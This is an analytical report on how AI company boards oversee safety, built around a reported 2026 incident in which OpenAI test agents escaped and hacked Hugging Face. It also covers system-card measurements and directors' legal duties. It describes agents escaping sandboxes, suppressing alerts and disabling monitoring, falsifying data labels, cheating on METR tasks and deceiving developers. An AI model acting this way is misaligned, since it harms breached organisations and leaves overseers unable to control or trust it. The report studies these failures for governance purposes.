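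The alert of 27 June was probably the most important missed chance. The security tool worked, and the responders correctly identified the source of the activity two weeks before the break-in. Fortune's criticism of inadequate monitoring is therefore fair only for the days of the attack itself. The failure in June was deciding that the activity was not serious enough to stop the test. OpenAI's account does not explain that advice. One plausible reason is that people expect a hacking test to produce hacking, so an alarm can look like a sign that the test is going well. The shuttle engineers had come to accept booster damage in much the same way.

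By 5 July the evidence was stronger, because agents had taken control of an internal system. The responders acted quickly and were sensible to repair the weaknesses, and they told the software's developer about one of them the next day. But they seem to have treated the incident mainly as a software fault, when it was also evidence about how the models behaved. Tests resumed two days later, and by 8 July agents had found another way out. Staff at Mid Staffordshire made a comparable mistake when they corrected the coding without reviewing the care.

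OpenAI also had useful figures that it examined only afterwards. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. OpenAI concluded that agents stuck on apparently impossible tasks had kept trying riskier methods. The company could easily have listed the unsolved tasks in June, though few people would then have read the list as a safety warning.

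### How far hindsight shapes the record

In its statement of 26 August, OpenAI writes that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response. In the technical report published the same day, the phrase is "could have", which means only that an earlier response was possible. OpenAI published both wordings even though likely lawsuits gave it reason to choose such words carefully.

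Hindsight makes the signals look clearer than they were. After the attack, OpenAI searched millions of model runs for the behaviour it now knew about, and found that agents had left their first file in the shared system on 20 April. Nobody could have recognised that file in April as the start of a problem. To judge the advice of 27 June, it would help to know how many alerts the security staff received that month and how many turned out to be harmless. The advice looks more reasonable if there were hundreds than if there were three.

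The same caution applies to OpenAI's claim that it could now catch such an attack. Before July, OpenAI had software that scanned models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on the hacking tests. It later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But by then OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its detection of this behaviour, so it would be surprising if the system had missed it.

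An incident in September is better evidence, because the staff had not seen it when they built the monitoring. A model reached the live internet during training, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But this shows only that the system caught one escape. An escape that it missed would not appear in the company's account until somebody found it another way.

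An absence of monitoring alerts may also mean less than directors assume. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), which cites the state's lawsuit. The company's willingness to report this counts in its favour.

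### Whether warnings reached the executives

OpenAI's account describes a failure to pass information upwards, while a New York Times report of 29 September 2026 describes something closer to a reluctance to know. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the report's opening. Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives that they were worried the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests needed to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

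The newspaper had seen messages, so its account is stronger evidence than an anonymous recollection. The claim that the company added no security measures in response comes from the workers, who were not authorised to speak. Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, concludes that management should go. A few emails are weak support for that conclusion, because executives in a large company receive many warnings and the published extracts do not show what else they knew or did.

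The newspaper's report and OpenAI's account can both be true. The emails were about weak monitoring in general, while OpenAI says the leaders handling the July incident did not know about one specific behaviour. But if the executives received the general warning, the absence of specific ones should have worried them more, because without monitoring on the hacking tests the company was unlikely to hear about trouble there. Mid Staffordshire's board was in the same position with its incident reports.

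California's attorney general makes stronger allegations in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026. The complaint accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped and of putting growth ahead of safety. It also alleges that the company admitted it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. No court had tested these claims when the state filed them. The number is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted, since one incident might be an agent briefly opening a forbidden web page or an agent breaking into another company.

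According to the Associated Press, OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. It said it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. A company that searches hard for loss-of-control incidents will also record more of them than one that doesn't look, so penalising companies only for the number recorded would give them a reason to look less.

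### The dismissed investigators

In early October, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a research organisation OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently. He said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR, and he described that communication as his job. The third, Jasmine Wang, said the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email, using access the company had given her for recruiting.

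OpenAI said that all three had mishandled sensitive information and that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the attack. Companies have to protect confidential information, and the details that would show who is right are not public.

Even if the dismissals were justified, colleagues who see investigators lose their jobs and do not know why may reasonably decide to keep their concerns to themselves. In a joint letter, the three wrote that current staff were afraid to speak up, though they could not measure this after leaving. Directors who want to hear about problems could ask for the evidence behind the dismissals and find out from someone other than the managers involved how the remaining staff viewed the decision.

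### What the Safety and Security Committee did

In July 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson said that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review of the attack (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). In the technical report, OpenAI describes the committee as providing independent, board-level oversight of safety and security. A separate internal group of safety leaders advises the company's management. The response teams reported regularly to executives throughout the incident.

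None of this shows when the committee first heard about the agents' behaviour or what questions it asked. The technical report lists key technical events to the minute, but the list doesn't mention any briefing for directors. If the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not understand the signs from May and June, the committee probably had not heard about those signs from them. It could have heard from somebody else, such as the team that saw the agent in May, but no published document suggests that it did.

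Asking what was monitored might have helped the committee more than another summary of results. Before the attack, according to OpenAI, the software that read models' reasoning covered many of the largest training runs and a significant majority of the company's internal use of coding agents. It did not cover the hacking tests, although they used some of the most capable models with the usual safeguards deliberately reduced. A dashboard would have looked reassuring despite this gap, just as a good hospital average can hide one bad ward. A director could have found the gap by asking which activities had no monitoring and how dangerous each was.

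A director would not have needed much technical knowledge to ask that question. One may have asked it, but the answer may have been misleading or the remedy too slow. At Chester, private minutes later showed what one non-executive had asked. Without such minutes, outsiders cannot tell whether a committee failed to ask questions or asked them and was not properly informed by executives. The California lawsuit may eventually bring OpenAI's records into court.

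### The Medicare portal, the pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI was also slow to discover another attack. In June 2026 its agents gained access to an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The company found this in August, at least a month later, compared with about a week for the attack on Hugging Face. It reported the Medicare incident on 10 September, at least ten days after discovering it. Some of the reporting delay could be legitimate, because a company has to establish what its agents did before it can describe the incident accurately.

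The two discoveries also differ in how much outside help OpenAI had. Hugging Face had already announced its break-in when OpenAI traced the agents, and Hugging Face confirmed that the stolen credentials matched. According to the attorney general's complaint, OpenAI learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it, whereas OpenAI says its own alert on 19 July started the investigation. Either way, the connection was much easier to make because Hugging Face had noticed the break-in and announced it. An organisation with weaker security might not have noticed, so a board should not treat a lack of outside complaints as a sign that its agents have stayed within bounds.

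After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards models for completing tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. The pause lasted two weeks, and the company delayed its largest planned training run for longer. It moved staff to security and safety work and said the cost and delay to its research were significant. In late September it announced a wider pause covering training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. Press accounts differed over whether the September escape or newly discovered incidents from the summer had prompted the wider pause.

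On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, discusses the company's decisions to pause training and hold back the model.

These decisions look like problem-sensing because they were expensive and began with unwelcome information. The August pause is weaker evidence, since the whole industry knew about the attack by then and the company had to be seen to respond. Even an expensive pause could count as comfort-seeking under the 2013 definition if it was partly a performance for outsiders. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence because it rested on internal tests, and outsiders would not have known the results if the company had released the model and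 kept quiet. But OpenAI made that decision while regulators and journalists were watching closely, and nobody can say whether it would have done the same a year earlier.

A smaller change may be better evidence of how the company now treats bad news. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June the test carried on because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, their uncertainty would be a reason to stop, much as in Thirlwall's protocol for hospitals. False alarms will now interrupt more work, and if there are many, staff will come under pressure to classify fewer alerts as severe. Directors could watch for that by asking how the number of severe alerts changes over time and who decides which alerts are severe.

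The public documents do not show whether directors or executives decided to pause and to shelve the model. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI also agreed in November to let four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards, though with access that appeared more limited than Altman had promised.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

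Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. This kind of error is hard for a board to spot, because the people running a misconfigured test believe that the model is contained and would sincerely report that the test is safe.

The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack. The timing alone does not show that the announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. If it did, Anthropic responded well to another company's accident, which hospital boards often failed to do after Mid Staffordshire, but evidence of a breach had been available for up to three months before anybody looked.

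The comparison also doesn't show which company's leaders were more alert. Three breached organisations and 80 losses of control are counts of different things, and each count depends on how thoroughly the company searched. Both companies publicly disclosed failures that embarrassed them, and leaders interested only in comfort would have tried not to. Anthropic's board would learn more from knowing how the company found the breaches and whether the same search covered every other test it had run since April.

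## What AI safety measurements can and cannot tell a board

Incidents come to light after something has gone wrong, so before a company releases a model, its directors depend mainly on tests. Board papers are private, but companies describe a model's tests and safeguards in long documents called system cards, which give a good idea of the evidence available to directors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a useful example because it covers many kinds of measurement and is fairly open about their faults. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, six weeks after announcing its part in the Hugging Face attack.

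### Would the evidence look different if the model were unsafe?

*Capability tests* measure what a model can do. OpenAI compares the results with two danger levels, High and Critical. It rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement. A high score is usually convincing because a model is unlikely to break into a well-protected browser by accident. Astra broke into one during an assessment in which experts supervised it but could not offer ideas. Memory can still inflate a score. In another test, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled and used a different, published one. A low score is weaker evidence because the testers may not have got the best out of the model, and OpenAI calls its results a lower bound.

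*Alignment tests* check whether a model stays within its limits when it has the chance to exceed them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI planted a honeypot, a tempting target outside the assigned task, in some extremely hard hacking problems. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, attacked the honeypot in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Sol's failures show that the test can catch a model that ignores limits, but it would miss one that recognised the trap or that ignored limits only in other situations.

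*Monitoring alerts* come from software that checks what models do in use, and often their written reasoning too. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions its research agents made in August 2026, or over 21,000 decisions. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of the most serious reach a person. A rise in that last number would be informative if Anthropic passes on everything above a fixed level of severity, but if it always passes on the top 50, the number will stay at 50 even when the agents behave worse.

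Incident counts depend on how hard a company looks for incidents. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection.

When a monitor finds no faults, the model may be behaving well, or the monitor may be missing faults, which could be worse than finding some. A company can test the monitor by planting faults and counting how many it catches. OpenAI does some of this with artificial cases. If the planted faults resemble real ones, knowing the catch rate helps a board tell a well-behaved model from a poor monitor.

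*Summary ratings* reduce all of this to a phrase. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the company had assessed another model, Fable 5, as posing "very low alignment risk", and reports no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. A rating made by comparison repeats any mistake in the earlier one. In a review published in May, METR (2026) judged that the AI research section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The conclusion could still be right, but among other problems, the section cited a survey about use of the model that METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

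Summaries can also lose caveats. OpenAI's one-page *Safety overview* (2026), to its credit, prominently reports that Astra has become harder to monitor. It also reports that Astra received about half as many serious misalignment flags as Sol, but does not mention evaluation awareness, which the full card gives as a limitation. Vaughan described the same weakness in NASA's executive summaries.

### Models that recognise the test

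Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a particular problem for alignment tests. Apollo Research, an outside group, spent three days testing Astra for deception and sabotage. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100.

That looks like a 200-fold improvement. But in its written reasoning across Apollo's tests, Astra often expressed awareness that it was being evaluated:

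| Model and reasoning effort | Samples with stated evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 27.7% |
| Astra, extra high | 41.1% |
| Astra, maximum | 50.6% |

Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. More runs would not have solved the problem. The estimate from the simulation is already precise, since 17 cases in 10,000 mean the rate of falsification there is probably between 0.10% and 0.27%, but a director wants to know the rate in real research.

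These percentages count only awareness that a model puts into words. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic as reporting that a model voiced such awareness less often than its predecessor did. Other analysis suggested that the model could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. A falling figure may therefore mean that a model notices fewer tests, or only that it mentions fewer. thezvi agreed with Anthropic that the model's awareness of tests was not yet distorting the results much.

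OpenAI tried to find out how much awareness of being tested mattered. It had Sol and Astra each produce the next turn in 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the software tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Stated awareness therefore does not explain the improvement, though unstated awareness might.

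OpenAI also showed a model pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The model picked wrong 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. This suggests the simulation was fairly realistic, at least to that model.

### One score and three answers

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Sol complicated the measurement by cheating more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count such runs.

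| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure could understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for doing the work when it only found the answer. Leaving out these attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which is partly why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

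METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. A board that received only the 11.3-hour figure would miss both the uncertainty and the cheating, and the cheating may matter more for safety.

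A similar choice, about how to score refusals, determined whether Astra crossed a biological threshold. The threshold was 80% on a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge. Astra scored 63%, but it had declined to answer some questions fully. When OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 90%. The higher figure is the more cautious one, because somebody might find a way around the refusals.

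### When a company's own models do the rating

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models perform. It found that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic says in its post about the index that it used its own models to make the ratings, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

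Shared blind spots may be a bigger problem than flattery, the more obvious worry. Suppose a researcher rescues a failing task by giving a colleague advice in the corridor. A model that reads only the log would miss this and could give Claude too much credit, which would make automation look more advanced than it is. The opposite error would be the comforting one, because directors would think people still controlled more of the work than they did. A consistent error would distort the trend less, but the error may change whenever the company upgrades the rating model.

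OpenAI relies on its own models too. It used GPT-5.4 Thinking to look for signs that Astra was reasoning about how people would grade or monitor it, and Sol to judge whether the simulated coding tasks looked real. Mid Staffordshire similarly asked staff to investigate complaints about their own area. AI companies have a better excuse, since nobody could carefully read 54,218 transcripts in the time available.

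People can check a sample instead. For something common, such as the share of tasks that Claude leads, a few hundred human ratings would expose a large error. Sampling works badly for rare events, though. Astra received 34 serious flags in the 54,218 tasks, so a random sample of 1,000 tasks would contain 0.6 flags on average, and more than half of such samples would contain none. Finding nothing wrong in 1,000 transcripts would therefore tell a reader little about serious misbehaviour, and planted faults are a better check for it.

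Outsiders have even less evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes public evidence on the automation of AI research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. This could let them compare the models' ratings with the work itself.

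### Tests that miss the dangerous setting

Astra's perfect score on the honeypot test came from two planted services in unusually hard hacking contests, and OpenAI warns that this is limited evidence about other tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, instead simulated hacking tests in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident.

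When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went after targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. Among other things, it invented identities to deceive software developers and offered them malicious code. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it went after outside targets in two of 500 runs. Nobody was harmed, because other models simulated everything Astra touched.

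The honeypot result and the 12% are consistent, but a board that saw only one of them would form a very different view of Astra. The effect of the instructions is encouraging but also slightly alarming, because safety may depend on whether an engineer remembers to include a sentence of instructions.

Evaluation awareness could make these results look worse than they should. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes identified real errors in the simulation. If it attacked only because it correctly believed the targets were fake, it might leave real ones alone. AISI does not yet know how far this explains the attacks. But other companies' models have wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated before doing things they were not allowed to do, so a model's belief that it is being tested is a poor reason to ignore a failure.

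OpenAI also knew that it had not measured some settings. Its tests of unwanted communication between agents did not cover agents working for the same user in the same coding tool, although staff had seen such communication inside the company. The simulated coding tasks covered only one new turn each, so they could reveal little about misbehaviour that develops over several days, as it did before the Hugging Face attack.

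### A specimen dashboard

The first version below uses OpenAI's published results, but the colours are invented. Green marks an improvement on Sol, and red marks a rating of Critical. Auto-review is a second model that can block commands it classifies as unsafe.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the honeypot | 55.4% | 0% | Green |
| Attempts to get round an auto-review block | 5% | 0% | Green |
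| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 | Green |
| Cyber capability | Below Critical | Critical | Red |

Every figure is accurate, but the green ratings only compare Astra with Sol, which attacked the honeypot more than half the time. A director could reasonably conclude that Astra is powerful but well behaved, when it could be safer than Sol and still not safe enough. The second version keeps the results and adds the information a director would need to question them. The suggestions for what should change each rating are illustrative.

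| Result for Astra | What the test left out | What should change the rating | Who disagrees or has contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks on the honeypot | Ordinary work and other kinds of target | Attacks in a different realistic setting | AISI: out-of-bounds actions in 60 of 499 runs |
| No attempts to get round auto-review | Other kinds of restriction | Frequent attempts to get round other restrictions | OpenAI's own test with other warnings: Astra looked for a way round in 19% of runs |
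| 34 serious flags | Long runs and customers' use | A low catch rate for planted faults | OpenAI's monitoring tests: Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's |
| Critical cyber capability | Live systems with people defending them | Repeated failure against fully protected targets | Irregular, an outside security company: no success against such targets |

The honeypot and auto-review results already meet the condition for changing the rating, so those rows would probably become amber, even though Astra's score in each is perfect. In the last row, Irregular's results give some reason to ask whether Critical is too high, although Astra did much better than Sol, solving 86 of 226 hacking challenges against Sol's 34. The rating still seems sensible because OpenAI's experts saw Astra break into a hardened browser and operating system.

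Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 in the third row could reflect poorer detection. OpenAI identified serious misbehaviour in the coding tasks by judging the models' written reasoning. In separate tests, Astra tended to write less reasoning than Sol and more often left out the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also sometimes succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring.

Suppose the monitor catches 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 37% of Astra's (both rates are invented). Sol's 73 flags would then represent about 91 cases and Astra's 34 flags about 92, so there would be no improvement. A smaller drop in the catch rate would account for part of the apparent improvement.

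OpenAI writes that it will not accept a further decline in monitorability beyond "a limit" unless it has new ways to demonstrate alignment, but the card does not give that limit. A director could ask for it before the next model's results arrive, because people who already have a result and a release date may be tempted to choose a limit the model meets.

The longer dashboard also has a weakness, because managers would normally fill it in. They could choose weak critics for the last column or describe a serious gap in a few reassuring words. This would be harder if outside testers wrote their own entries.

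### Measurements that brought bad news

OpenAI could fairly reply that its tests have done more than reassure its leaders. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from expert assessments and tests run over the previous few days. It also kept a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs paused until they could meet stricter security rules. It later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests.

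The reply is strong because these results led to costly action. The cyber rating is the weaker example because it also advertises how capable the model is, and OpenAI released Astra, with additional safeguards, less than four weeks after the announcement. A finding that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its permissions does not appeal to customers in that way.

Evaluation awareness also makes this kind of result the hardest to obtain. A model that hides bad behaviour during tests will pass them, so a board usually learns more from a failure than from a pass. The exception is when a model misbehaves only because it classifies its situation as unreal.

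But boards may never see the failures if developers keep retraining and retesting a model until it passes. The final score could then reflect better behaviour, or a model that has learned to recognise the test. Directors can ask to see the first result as well as the last, and ask whether the developers used the test during training. OpenAI built both the auto-review test and the test with other warnings after Astra had finished training, which makes those results more informative than a pass on a test used during training.

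## Duties, rules and practices for AI company boards

Directors can ask for a model's first test results as well as its last, but the law seldom requires them to. It deals mostly with whether a board has a way to learn about dangers, and much less with how carefully directors consider what they are told.

### Caremark, Marchand and Boeing

Delaware law governs the duties of directors at both Anthropic and OpenAI's main business, because both are Delaware corporations. The standard for oversight is named after *Caremark*, a 1996 decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears business disputes. *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) explains that directors can be personally liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any system for reporting problems to them, or if they had a system and consciously failed to monitor it.

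In both situations, directors are liable only if they acted in bad faith, meaning that they knew they were not doing their duty. Carelessness is not enough. Francis believed that the Mid Staffordshire board had acted in good faith, so its members would probably have escaped liability under this standard.

Stockholders also face a procedural obstacle because the claim belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether the company sues. Stockholders who want to sue on its behalf must give specific facts showing that the board cannot judge the claim fairly, for instance because most directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. Delaware judges often call this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

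*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that suing directors over their oversight was not hopeless. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak in 2015. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products and laid off over a third of its workforce, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. The directors argued that Blue Bell had complied with food regulations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because nominal compliance did not mean that the board itself had a system for monitoring food safety, as Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) reports.

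Zurn, a judge of the Court of Chancery, applied the same reasoning to Boeing two years later. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone on board. In both crashes, new software that depended on a single sensor forced the plane's nose down. The table lists what the stockholders alleged in each lawsuit.

| | Blue Bell | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee for product safety | None | None until April 2019, after both crashes |
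| Required safety reports from managers | None | None; the chief executive wrote when he chose to |
| Regular time for safety at board meetings | None | None until after the second crash |
| Bad news | Managers had warnings of possible contamination, but the minutes do not show that they told the board | The internal body that reviewed safety concerns had no link to the board |
| What directors did hear | Favourable information about food safety | Production, progress towards certification, injuries to factory workers |

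Boeing's directors had inspected factories and heard about a programme to reduce workplace injuries, much as the managers on the Deepwater Horizon asked about trips and hand injuries. About a week after the first crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told them that the 737 MAX fleet was safe. The board's first call about the crash was optional. In February 2019 the directors decided to delay an investigation, although newspapers had already questioned the aircraft's safety. The second crash followed within weeks. Zurn wrote that the board had "passively accepted management's assurances and opinions".

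She was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so she had to treat the stockholders' specific allegations as true. No trial tested them, because the parties settled later that year for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

Lawyers have read these decisions cautiously. Jones Day did not think *Marchand* signalled a "sea change". *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) places the Boeing decision in a series of recent cases that followed a "corporate trauma". The trauma matters because stockholders rarely sue over poor oversight that has not yet cost them anything.

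The Boeing stockholders built their case from company records, obtaining over 44,100 documents before they sued. Zurn thought it reasonable to infer that any evidence helpful to the directors but missing from these documents did not exist. Weil Gotshal (2021) therefore reminded boards to document their safety oversight in records that stockholders could later inspect. Delaware has since limited inspection mostly to formal board materials, which makes the minutes even more important. The advice is sound, but a board that keeps records mainly for a future judge is managing how it looks to outsiders, which was part of the original definition of comfort-seeking.

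### How far the duty reaches OpenAI and Anthropic

Blue Bell was privately held, so the duty of oversight applies to private companies too. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Directors of such corporations must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit, but stockholders can still bring oversight claims. No court seems to have applied *Caremark* to a developer of frontier AI models yet.

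Zurn emphasised that aircraft safety was "mission critical" for Boeing and that outside regulators governed it. A court would probably accept that model safety is just as central to an AI company. The point about regulation is weaker for AI companies, because they have had few binding safety rules to follow.

OpenAI's board already had a Safety and Security Committee when the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, so stockholders would struggle to show that the directors had set up no oversight system. Stockholders could argue instead that the directors ignored warnings, but public documents do not show that the committee knew of the agents' earlier escapes. The directors have known since July 2026 that such an attack can happen, so stockholders would have a stronger claim if a similar accident followed.

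Even a successful claim compensates only the company. Neither Hugging Face nor a member of the public harmed by a model could use it. If an accident hurt outsiders but barely affected the developer's value, stockholders would have little to recover.

A comfort-seeking board can also meet the standard with little effort. A committee that meets every quarter, receives a dashboard and minutes its discussion has a system and can show that it monitors that system. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, Nora Denzel, lead independent director of the chip company AMD, calls this "vibe governance", where a company has a policy, a framework, some training and a new tool, and everyone feels reassured. She wants directors to ask "what evidence shows they work".

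### What current rules ask of leaders

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to comply. The code is optional, but European regulators have been able to enforce the duties themselves since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code's safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

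Signatories agree to divide responsibility for systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. The chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), includes a model arrangement that counts as compliance:

- A board committee or other independent body oversees how the company manages the risk.
- Executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates.
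- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and must not run research or products.
- A further person, such as a head of internal audit, gives the board assurance that the arrangements are adequate.

Leaders must make sure that their safety team has enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is easy to overlook, but a safety team is not very independent if it has to borrow computers from the team it is checking.

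Signatories also promise to promote a healthy risk culture, for which the code gives seven example indicators:

1. Leaders set the tone, for instance by clearly explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
2. People can communicate clearly about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them.
3. Staff who assess and reduce risk have the incentives and independence to judge it without bias.
4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework.
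5. Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on their reports.
6. The company informs workers of its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
7. The company does not retaliate in any form against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe.

The fifth indicator is probably the most useful to a board because it counts an absence of reports against the company, whereas on most dashboards that absence looks like good news. The fourth depends on whose answers directors see, since managers gave rosier answers than frontline staff in the hospital surveys. None of the seven covers whether leaders have recently discovered a serious problem, which would be a more direct sign of problem-sensing.

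The code also gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days to report a death. Each period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company that takes months to notice a breach can still report it on time. A board that checks only whether reports met the deadline would miss that delay.

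California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they govern it internally. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and give staff who work on these risks a way to report concerns anonymously. The company must update the person who raised a concern every month on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Officers and directors do not receive reports that accuse them of wrongdoing.

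SB 53 does not require outside audits, while Illinois's SB 315 addresses them. Under any law that addresses audits, a board should look closely at what the auditor is asked to check, because an auditor who only checks that a company follows its own framework will not notice a risk that the framework leaves out.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers to adapt, based mainly on the European code and partly on SB 53. It has ready-made sections on responsibilities, resources and risk culture. A template like this saves a small company months of work, but it also makes it easy to produce a respectable framework without making any difficult decisions.

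### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves". Each company agreed to four layers of control:

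1. Controls that monitor its models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that any problems are fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same things.
4. An independent board committee that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The fourth layer could matter most because it lets the outside auditor report to the directors without going through the chief executive. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government does not choose the auditors and that the accord sets no common testing method. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor and still comply with the accord's terms.

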